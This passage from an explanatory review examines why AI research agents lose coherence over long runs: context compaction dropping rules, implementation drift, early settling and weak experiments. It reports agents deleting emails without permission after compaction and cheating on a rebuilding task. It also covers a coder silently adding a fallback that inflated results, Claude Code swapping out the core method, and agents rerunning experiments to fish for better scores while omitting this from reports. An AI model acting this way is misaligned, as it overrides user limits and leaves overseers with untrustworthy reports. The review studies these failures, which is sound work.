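However, shortening the history can make performance decline faster over a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models synthetic tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the models had the full history, and by about half when they had a shortened history and a carried-forward record of the current state. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. The result fits equally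 well with the simpler explanation that the shortened history lacked something the models needed. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the exact rates matter little.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of a long task to 44 per cent in the last third. This fall may not show degradation, because a balance that goes wrong at step five is usually still wrong at step twenty. Accuracy would fall in this way even if the system made new errors at a constant rate.

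### What compaction leaves out

*KVMem* (2026) argues that better summarising can't fully prevent compaction from losing information a run needs. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, training might fail at a high learning rate in one run and at a low one in another, while both summaries record only that the agent tuned the learning rate. If a later step depends on the difference, no model can recover it from the summary. To keep the right details, the summariser would have to predict which ones later steps will need.

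*Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) reports that summaries lose exact numbers and exceptions first. In its example, a summary keeps the fact that a cancer drug works against several related proteins but loses the measurements of how well it works against each. Summaries also become less predictable in length and content as the history grows, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), so an agent may have to rediscover what it knew an hour earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed. In a research run, the agent could then try the same fix again.

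How much compaction hurts depends on what else the agent can read. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied the point at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, on tasks that included reproducing machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same wherever it began. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper-reproduction task when compaction came earliest, though that task covered only three papers, with two runs for each setting. A plausible explanation for the stable scores is that the goal never changed and the agents' code stayed on disk, so they could recover most of what a summary had dropped by reading their own files.

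Rules about how to work had no such backup. One of the tasks, rebuilding a program from its behaviour, had three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth about two, because each summary built on the last and nothing restored a lost rule. This happened even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

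Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of users' instructions about what to build, but about 36 per cent of those about how to work or what to leave alone. A summary of a research run could therefore keep the instruction to improve a model's test score but lose the instruction never to tune on the test data. The loss would not show in the test score, which might even rise.

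When an agent loses a rule and then breaks it, the loss isn't necessarily the cause. In the program-rebuilding task, cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They had an agent suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the experimenters restated the instruction after compaction, violations fell from 30 to 13, and those 13 happened with the instruction in the user's latest message.

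The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of only 17 per cent of such constraints across chats, tool use and long research sessions. Most were small open-weight models, so the best systems probably keep more. Retention fell as the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also attributes instruction drift in its six-day runs to context rot during compaction.

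### The Lossfunk study

These experiments isolate single mechanisms, but a study from the research group Lossfunk shows how such mechanisms combine with other problems over whole projects. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose mainly for its long context window. The agents generated ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised failed projects and outlined papers. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the papers. The agents shared a folder for each project, and each agent's prompt listed the available files.

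Starting from more than 135 published papers, the system and its human organisers narrowed the candidates to four ideas:

| Idea | Runs | Outcome | Main failures, as Trehan and Chopra classify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | 2 | Failed during execution | Implementation drift; habits from training data |
| Tree-search planning inside a model of an unpredictable environment | 1 | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift; poor experimental design |
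| Training such a model on a vision model's perceptions instead of pixels | 1 | Failed at evaluation | Implementation drift; habits from training data |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules from inconsistencies in its answers | 2 | Paper accepted | Habits from training data; memory and context problems |

The accepted paper was submitted to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers scored it 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer gave it a 4, a borderline acceptance. The detection method had failed its first test, and the revision agent changed the research question to why it failed. The paper concluded that well-trained chatbots word their refusals so consistently that the method misclassifies attacks as harmless requests.

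People still helped by choosing this idea because it looked feasible, prompting the agents during execution, spotting degenerate outputs that the system had missed, and toning down the paper's claims. The project also only required analyzing existing models' answers, with no complicated network to train.

The table lists memory problems among the main failures only for the project that succeeded, while it lists implementation drift for all three that failed. Four projects are too few to establish a pattern, and the successful one had more opportunities to show memory problems because it reached the writing stage. Still, the table gives little evidence that forgetting stopped the other three.

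### Records that existed but went unused

While writing code, Claude Code forgot the planned hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and declared its own, so the organisers could no longer tell which conditions an experiment had run under. The agent also misremembered functions from early in a project, calling them with the wrong arguments or calculating metrics inconsistently. When outlining a paper, it relied on recent results and did not open the earliest idea and hypothesis files, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no reason for doing them.

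In each case the correct information was still on disk, and the agent's prompt listed the idea file. A perfect archive would not have helped unless the agent had opened it. This is still a loss of coherence, but it came from a failure to retrieve information rather than to store it.

Trehan and Chopra responded by putting the settings in one configuration file and mentioning that file in every task prompt. They also had Claude Code write a log at the end of each session, recording the work completed, the decisions with their reasons, and the exact files changed. The agent had to add each log as a new entry, without overwriting or summarising earlier ones. This rule avoids the loss of detail caused by repeated compaction.

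The logs reportedly helped, but no test compared results with and without them. The number of files kept growing until it was hard to find the right one. The instruction to consult the configuration file was also in a general instruction file that Claude Code sometimes overrode, so recording a decision did not guarantee that a later session would follow it.

### How a planner became an actor-critic

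The tree-search project shows implementation drift with very little forgetting. The plan was to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change, together with a planner that searches ahead through a tree of possible moves. The new idea was to pass planning errors back through the search to adjust the world model, so that it would be most accurate where the planner relied on it.

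The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training loop sent it batches, which caused errors and multiplied the computation. After an hour, training had completed less than 1 per cent of its steps, and it then ran into the time limits of Modal, the cloud service it was running on. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault in the method. It rewrote the training script, replacing the tree search with an actor-critic, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. In its log, Claude Code described the change as a new strategy that kept the project's "joint optimization" and was far more efficient.

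Claude Code was right that the job could not finish. Training was progressing at under 1 per cent an hour and would have taken more than 100 hours, but the planning agent had recommended the project as feasible within six hours on one processor. An expert had warned about the computing requirements before the run, but the planning stages never dealt with them. Claude Code replaced the part that made the project worth doing, when it could have fixed the mismatch over batches, tried a smaller version of the same planner, or reported that the plan was infeasible.

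The log entry shows that the system had not forgotten the original idea, so a better memory would not have prevented the swap. The evaluation agent noticed the swap and noted that the method's name no longer described the algorithm, although it also called the change technically sound. By then, both the new system and the baseline were avoiding nearly every accident in the simple grid game used for testing, so the game could not show which was better. Restoring the planner would probably not have produced a useful result.

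### Habits from training data

An agent that seems to have forgotten an instruction may be reverting to whatever was most common in its training data. In the Hanabi project, the model kept installing an unmaintained version of the game's software despite instructions to use an alternative. Even when the code contained the correct import, the model misattributed unrelated errors to it and switched back to the old one. Elsewhere, Claude Code loaded a dataset's usual prompt and response columns and ignored a separate context column that the experiment needed. When asked to follow modern practice, it rewrote an existing baseline in PyTorch, the more popular framework, which caused a series of incompatibilities.

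Forgetting can make it easier for a habit to override an instruction, because the instruction has less influence on the model after a long history. Comparing the run with a fresh session can also help separate the two causes. If the model returns to the old library even when the instruction is in a short prompt, the habit is strong enough to override the instruction without forgetting.

### Silent substitutions and unread results in Agon

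The agent in the tree-search project recorded its change, but *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes changes that went unreported. Its system, Agon, has a scientist agent that plans and interprets experiments, coder agents that write and run the code, and an auditor agent that checks their work. When a coder met an obstacle, it sometimes simplified the method without telling the scientist, which then interpreted the results as if the planned method had produced them. Only someone who compared the code with the plan could see the difference.

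One project trained a router, a small program that chooses which of several robot-control models should handle a task. The router was not supposed to use the best model, because the project was testing whether a group of weaker models could beat it. But the code contained a hidden fallback that switched to the best model whenever the router was unsure. For weeks, the scientist agent reported the inflated success rates as progress. People became suspicious because the rates were too good. The coder then removed one path to the fallback but left another, and people had to read the code themselves to remove the rest. They discarded about ten rounds of work. This account comes from Agon's case study of itself, which doesn't establish whether the coder had lost the exclusion rule or had added the fallback for convenience.

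Results also went missing without any compaction. Agon tracked its tests in a table of models and tasks, but the table was missing some finished evaluations. The scientist read the table, not the disk, and concluded that those tests had not run. A larger context window would not have helped, because the results never entered it. In another case, an update to the project's state file silently overwrote instructions that people had written there, and the agents then worked from a file that no longer contained them.

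Sun and colleagues also list memory degradation as a separate failure. Their examples are coders that declare their own settings and papers that read like lists of experiments. These match Trehan and Chopra's examples so closely that they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Comparing the plan with the code that ran

These failures are hard to find in a final report because the agent that changed the method often writes the description of it. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) uses the term "binding drift" for a run in which a person approves one plan and a later edit causes the system to execute another. Storing a copy of the approved plan with the report doesn't prevent this if nothing ties the plan to the executed code. The change can also be hard to spot because edits to a metric or a comparison group are made in the same files as edits to a folder path.

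The check therefore starts with the algorithm, data, baselines, settings and measure of success that define the planned experiment. A reviewer finds each one in the code and configuration that ran, then uses the file history to locate the first departure from the plan. Names are unreliable evidence, since the script that replaced the tree search kept the planner's initials in its filename. Comments can be more revealing. In the Hanabi project, a comment in one generated program described it as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation", and the program ran the heavy computation only when an optional setting was turned on.

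The log entries around the first departure then help to identify the cause:

| Likely cause | What the files show |
|---|---|
| Compaction dropped the decision | The decision appears before compaction but not in the summary or in any file the agent opened afterwards. The departure comes later. |
| The agent did not consult the record | A file holds the correct decision, but the log shows no attempt to open it before the departure. |
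| A habit from training took over | The instruction is in the context, and the agent may have followed it at first. The code returns to a popular default, often after an unrelated error. |
| The agent treated a slow job as a broken one | The step counter is still rising and there is no crash. A timeout or a complaint about speed comes just before a simpler method. |

For a slow job, dividing the elapsed time by the share of steps completed gives a rough estimate of the total time. If that total fits the budget, the agent should have waited. If it doesn't, as in the tree-search project, the agent had good reason to stop the job but still needed to report any change of method. Sun and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. An agent expected a job to take five hours and set an alarm for then, but the code crashed after five seconds, and the error message sat in the log for hours without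 the agent checking it.

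## Settling too early, repeating ideas and failing to start again

An agent can remember its question, carry out its plan and still do poor research, because it drops a good idea after one weak test or keeps working on a bad one. To distinguish this from forgetting, an evaluator needs an open-ended question, complete logs and graders who know the subject well. In 2026, CRUX, a group led from Princeton University, ran a study that met these conditions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the results as conference submissions.

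### Two six-day projects

One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that, without correct answers to check against, warns when a model that predicts from tables of data is losing accuracy on new data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credit, a separate allowance for renting processors, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. They could check their spending and the time left at any time.

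The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The engineering was not the problem, since the agents debugged their rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nor were the opening ideas, which both graders thought resembled their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues later repeated the detector question with a different model and scaffold, and the three runs compare as follows:

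| | Persona run | Detector run | Detector rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8, OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.8, OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex |
| Exploration | 42 hours planned, about 5 used | Six approaches rejected within 14 hours | Most of the run spent moving between hypotheses |
| Model credit spent | Just over a third | About 41% | All of it, in just over two days |
| Verdict | 2/6 from the human author | 1/6 from the human author | AI reviewers rejected the drafts |

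The persona agent planned to compare three methods. A quick test of one gave some positive results, and the agent dropped the other two without trying them. Its most ambitious planned claim was that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviour outside the training. An early test found no such transfer, so the agent gave up that claim. It then used a lot of computing time to show that its negative finding held in larger models and in a second model family.

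The detector agent had more than 100 hours left before its original deadline when it rejected the last of its six approaches. It then wrote a paper arguing that the signals inside such a model give a detector no advantage, without ever trying a different kind of solution.

Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too quickly in their pilot runs. They tried to prevent this by having the scaffold bar agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still settled early.

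### How weak tests remove the bold ideas

Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Small datasets usually give an experiment low power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that is really there. The agents also began with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down to less ambitious ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this combination led the agents to settle on the weakest approach.

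Suppose an agent has four ideas that would all work. It tests them from boldest to safest and keeps the first that passes. If the test detects a working idea only 30 per cent of the time, the agent keeps the boldest idea in 30 per cent of runs and rejects the boldest three in 34 per cent. If the test detects a working idea 90 per cent of the time, the agent rejects all three in only one run in a thousand. The problem is probably worse in real projects, because bold claims tend to need larger experiments than safe ones. Weak tests can also make a negative paper look well supported, because every failed test seems to count as evidence for it.

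Failing a weak test should lower confidence in an idea only slightly. For example, an idea might have a 30 per cent chance of working, and a test might wrongly pass 5 per cent of useless ideas. If the test has 30 per cent power, meaning it passes 30 per cent of ideas that work, failing it lowers the idea's chance of working to 24 per cent. If the test has 90 per cent power, failing it lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. If six independent ideas with the same starting chance all failed the weak test, there would still be an 81 per cent chance that at least one of them works, compared with 23 per cent if they had all failed the strong test.

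Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, made the same objection, calling it "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. But Nguyen also wrote that, from experience in the field, the signals the agent rejected don't work. So the agent was probably right to drop all six. Stronger tests would have confirmed this, but the agent would still have needed a new idea.

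Weak tests seem to have done more damage in the persona run. David Africa, who graded that paper, thought the transfer tests failed largely because the training sets were small, since the behaviours are hard to produce even with good data. Repeating the test on larger models didn't fix this because the weakness was in the training data.

A test by the research group Epoch AI gives a clearer case of an agent dropping a method that works. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper on this technique in training, and showed signs of having memorised its details. It tried to implement the technique but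 abandoned it after several negative experiments. Because the technique had worked for the people who published it, the fault was more likely in the implementation or the tests than in the idea.

### Rejections answered with caveats

Each CRUX agent could send its draft to a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications but changed little about the research design. Africa observed during the persona run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

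The AI reviews found many of the same faults as the human graders. Africa objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main personality traits, and the agent's own final review made the same complaint, calling them "the friendliest possible case". The detector agent's final review noted that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that no advantage existed, which was close to Nguyen's main criticism. But the reviews listed these objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

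Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the three outside AI reviewing tools they could use. That tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were much more critical. Both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that the agents could recognise good research but not produce it. They can't confirm this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews were also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject", which suggests that the paper could be repaired, while the human graders thought it needed to be replaced with a different one.

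This pattern is fairly easy to find in a run's files by comparing each review with the changes that followed it. If successive reviews object to the same dataset and the revisions change only the wording, the agent had the information it needed but didn't act on it.

The agents corrected individual results but did not reconsider their projects as a whole. The persona agent compared its method with a rival, giving both the same training budget, and accepted the result, which overturned its headline claim. The detector agent noticed a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, checked the statistics and found an error. To reconsider the whole project, either agent could have started a subagent with an empty context window and no knowledge of the failed attempts. They routinely used subagents for other jobs but rarely for this. The nearest thing to a new start came during the extension,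 when the persona agent spent nine hours testing a new method. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and finished.

The study's researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The difference matters because a fresh session might free an agent from its early conclusions but wouldn't make it more creative. Notes alone don't seem to be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, with a scratchpad for recording lessons, and did not improve.

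### Instructions that the agents stopped following

Both agents broke explicit rules. Their papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and the conference could have rejected them without review for that alone. Their abstracts were also too long. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Early in the run, both acknowledged the rules about exploration time, but they later ignored them.

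Kirgis and colleagues attribute this instruction drift to compaction, which could well explain the overlong papers and the unused credit. Crashes that cleared the agents' context may have added to the drift. An agent can easily count pages at the end of a run if it still knows there is a limit. The short exploration is weaker evidence of forgetting, because the scaffold let a subagent waive the 48-hour rule. An agent could still have had the rule in its context and ended its exploration early because the subagent was too lenient. The log should show which happened, since it would contain a record of any waiver.

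In the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold put nearly all the instructions in one file, which the agent read on every turn. The agent still ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution, and handed in a draft with misformatted figures and no appendices. Forgotten instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the weak research in that run.

### Unspent and overspent budgets

When the two original runs ended, each agent had well over $1,500 of its model credit left. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Early stopping has also occurred on PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train small language models. According to a note on its leaderboard, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

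GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It used up the same $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a promising one only after most of the money was gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. The rerun improved on the original in one way, because the agent found and used a dataset with real changes over time, while the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

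One agent used too little of its budget, the other went through its budget too fast, and neither set aside enough for a large test of its best idea. Telling an agent to use its whole budget would address only the underspending. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and so have little sense of how much an agent can do in an hour. They doubt that more time would have changed the result, since the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning. More thinking at each step may help more than extra time. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, the same model produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the graders.

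The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from the pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, a mistake much like rejecting a hypothesis after one small experiment.

### How far the CRUX results extend

Five runs on two machine learning questions, counting the pilots and the rerun, are too few to show how often agents fail in this way. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Africa commented in an aside that the persona paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which an ordinary reviewer would have no reason to hold against it. But anyone can check the page count, or see that a seventh signal might work even though six failed.

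The agents also had to deliver a paper, so an agent whose ideas had all failed had little choice but to report a negative result. The negative papers are therefore weak evidence of poor judgment. The detector agent's failure to look for another approach, with more than 100 hours left, is stronger evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they read the logs. They released the reviews and most of the other material for others to check. Before the runs, they asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen.

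Tests of newer models have found related problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary pieces of Epoch AI's work and graded them as the organisation would grade its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Rerunning the experiment with a larger budget would have exposed the mistake.

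Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. These were everyday staff tasks, so this tendency probably doesn't depend on days of accumulated history.

### When new ideas run out

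An agent that never settles can still make little progress if it mostly repeats earlier ideas. In a 2024 Stanford study, duplicates accumulated as a language model generated more research ideas.

This can happen without any forgetting or decline in the model. Suppose a model draws each proposal at random from a pool of 200 equally likely ideas. Its first 100 proposals will contain about 79 different ideas, and the next 300 will add only about 94 more. After 1,000 proposals, almost every new proposal is a repeat. The run degrades because each proposal is less likely to be new than the one before.

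A list of earlier ideas would let the agent skip the repeats and get through the pool in 200 proposals, but it wouldn't make the pool any larger. Adding such a list to the agent's context window in a real run can therefore help identify why it repeats itself. If the repetition stops, the agent had lost track of its earlier work. If the agent starts rewording old ideas or switches to trivial variations, it has probably run out of distinct ideas.

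When separate runs repeat the same idea, forgetting can't be the cause, because no run knew what the others did. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an existing program that passed through the training images 10.5 times. Every run of both models made the same main change, cutting the number of passes to between 9 and 9.75. Most of their gains came from adjusting the length of training, which the post classes as a shallow modification. The newer Claude Fable started from a faster program and added changes of its own, so the range of ideas seems to depend partly on the model.

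The change that all the runs made did save time, but this similarity makes it less useful to run an agent many times in the hope of getting different approaches. Ten runs that share one idea cost ten times as much as one run and may explore little more.

Agents can also repeat experiments, and whether a repeat is useful or misleading depends on what the agent reports. In the Epoch AI test of training techniques, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. When they struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training and kept the better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out.

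If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat its true average by about 1.5 points. A careful researcher would run the same ten experiments and report the average and the spread. Fishing for a lucky result shows up in a run's files as a series of near-identical configurations, with only the best result in the report. After Owen and Bye excluded gains of this kind, Fable 5's technique showed no improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gain after similar training times.

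### Stopping in worlds with known laws

To judge whether an agent stopped too soon, an evaluator has to know what was left to find, which nobody knows in real research. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) avoided this problem by using five simulated worlds whose rules they had written themselves. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five rules, which differ from those on Earth so that a model can't recall them from training.

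The Albert system divides the work between several agents. An Explorer makes the first observations, using three to six simulated instruments. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks one, and a Technician carries it out. A Chronicler compacts the log by summarising older parts in a knowledge base. The cycle repeats until the Director judges the theory complete and submits it. After 24 hours, the Director has to submit the best theory so far.

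The best of three runs in each world found these numbers of rules:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Cause and effect | All but 1 | All |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

In three of the five worlds, even the best runs ended with at least two rules missing. The Director may have stopped too early, or it may still have been searching when the 24 hours ran out. Rowstron and Chadha don't report when each run stopped, so we can't tell how often Albert submitted an incomplete theory with time left.

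The scoring also hides overconfidence. It gives no credit for a partly correct rule but deducts nothing for a false one. A theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with the same three correct rules and the rest marked unknown. Taking the best of three runs raises the scores further. A model that solved a world in 30 per cent of its runs would solve it at least once in three attempts about 66 per cent of the time.

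Rowstron and Chadha divide each model's score by its running time. This measure can reward stopping early. An agent that found three of five rules in two hours would score nearly twice as many points per minute as one that found all five in six hours. Rowstron and Chadha caution that a fast model with shallow theories can look efficient on easy tasks.

ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) also describes a separate test in which stopping at the right moment was part of the task. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. The first 15 experiments were free, and each one after that reduced the score. The measurements contained random noise but the final score did not, so an agent that stopped after one excellent reading might have chosen a material that only looked good because of noise.

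When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini's materials were better on average, but it spent much more on them. When GPT-5.4 could also read general advice from its earlier runs, its average fell to about 22 experiments. Its best runs kept the leading candidate, tried a few small changes to it and then explicitly decided to stop. One submitted after 21 experiments, only six of which carried a cost.

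Stopping after 21 experiments can be sensible here because each further experiment has a known price and gives a noisy measurement of whether the material is improving. The CRUX agents also paid for each experiment, but their tasks were open-ended and gave no such measurement.

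## Shallow and badly controlled experiments

An agent can carry out an experiment exactly as planned and still learn little from it, as happened with the small, hand-picked datasets in the six-day CRUX runs. Such an experiment often looks complete in the finished report, with a baseline (the existing method that the new one has to beat), a table of results and a gain. Several signs suggest that the gain may not mean much:

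| In the report | Possible problem | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One score per method, with no spread | The gain is luck | Several runs of both methods with different random seeds |
| One small or artificial dataset | The effect doesn't carry over to real data | A second, harder dataset |
| An old or untuned baseline | Any competent method would win | A run of the strongest recent method |
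| More tuning, data or training time for the new method | The extra effort explains the gain | Equal budgets for both methods |
| A measure that doesn't match the claim, such as accuracy for a claim about cost | The claim remains untested | A direct measurement of what the report claims |

These faults are evidence of degradation only if they become more common as a run goes on.

### How a one-seed gain disappears

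Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it changes the final score even if everything else stays the same. Suppose an agent trains a baseline and a new method once each, and the new method wins by 1.4 points. Someone then repeats the comparison with four more seeds:

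| Seed | Baseline | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 79.8 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 79.4 | 80.7 | +1.3 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 79.5 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 80.9 | +0.5 |
| Average | 80.4 | 80.5 | +0.1 |

The 1.4-point gain has almost vanished. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a new method that is no better than the baseline will still win by a point or more in about 17 per cent of one-seed comparisons. With five seeds for each method, its average will win by that much in only about 2 per cent of comparisons. Recording the seed lets other people reproduce the original gain exactly, but the gain is still due to luck.

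### An independent test of Sakana's 2024 system

The first AI Scientist made several of these mistakes when outsiders tried it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. They supplied a simple algorithm, a standard dataset of film ratings and two sample ideas. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten ideas. It classed all twelve as new, although several were well-known techniques.

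Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors, and it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. The other seven became papers, at a cost of about $6 each. One presented a supposedly energy-efficient algorithm. Its predictions were more accurate, but that isn't evidence of lower energy use. Training took 115 seconds instead of 116, and the algorithm used more memory. The paper didn't discuss whether the one-second saving was due to chance or whether it outweighed the extra memory.

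Another experiment concerned cross-validation, which tests a model on different parts of the data, or folds, in turn. It aimed to save energy by using fewer folds. The system planned to try two, three, four and five folds, but it used two every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the new method can only save energy.

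*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes both failures to lost information. It argues that the system had no way to keep the energy goal in force, and that later revisions of the code lost the planned numbers of folds. The details in the original evaluation fit this explanation poorly. The energy paper reported both time and memory, so the system was still tracking its use of computing resources. In the cross-validation experiment, the system added 818 characters to the script in the first round of coding, and the script's length didn't change in the next four rounds. The restriction to two folds was therefore almost certainly there from the first round. The whole script was about 7,000 characters long, a tiny fraction of GPT-4o's context window.

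Beel and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covered one topic and one template, and that they chose the single small dataset themselves. They also tested a 2024 model, so the failure count is mainly of historical interest.

### The paper that passed peer review

Sakana's team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers came from the 2025 version of the AI Scientist, which reruns its best experiments with several seeds. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. Only one of the three papers passed the acceptance threshold. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 were higher than those of 55 per cent of the papers by people, according to Sakana AI. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

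Lu and colleagues point out that the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each of the three AI papers had a 70 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass 97 per cent of the time. If each had a 20 per cent chance, at least one would pass about half the time. One pass is therefore compatible with very different success rates. Because the developers submitted only the best run for each idea, the success rate for a single run could also be lower than the rate for the submitted papers.

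The accepted paper tested a penalty intended to help a network understand new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty didn't help, which fit the workshop's focus on negative results. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57 per cent of the test examples also appeared in the training data. This overlap could have hidden a real benefit, although overlap usually makes a method look better than it is. If the penalty raised accuracy by 10 points on new examples and made no difference on repeated ones, the test would show a gain of only 4.3 points. Repeating the experiment with other seeds wouldn't reveal the problem if the overlap remained.

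The original idea included translation and other real language tasks, but the paper tested only short, artificial arithmetic expressions. It also described the penalty unclearly. One reviewer thought the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, its internal memory, when it actually applied to the representation of the input. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop, but judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Passing peer review was therefore weak evidence that the experiment was sound.

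### Four faults tested separately

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed a separate test for each of four faults, because finding a fault in a finished paper doesn't show what led the system to make it. They tested the 2025 AI Scientist, with a substitute coding model, and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that covers the work from literature review to report. To keep the models from relying on memorised results, they invented a task in which a program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

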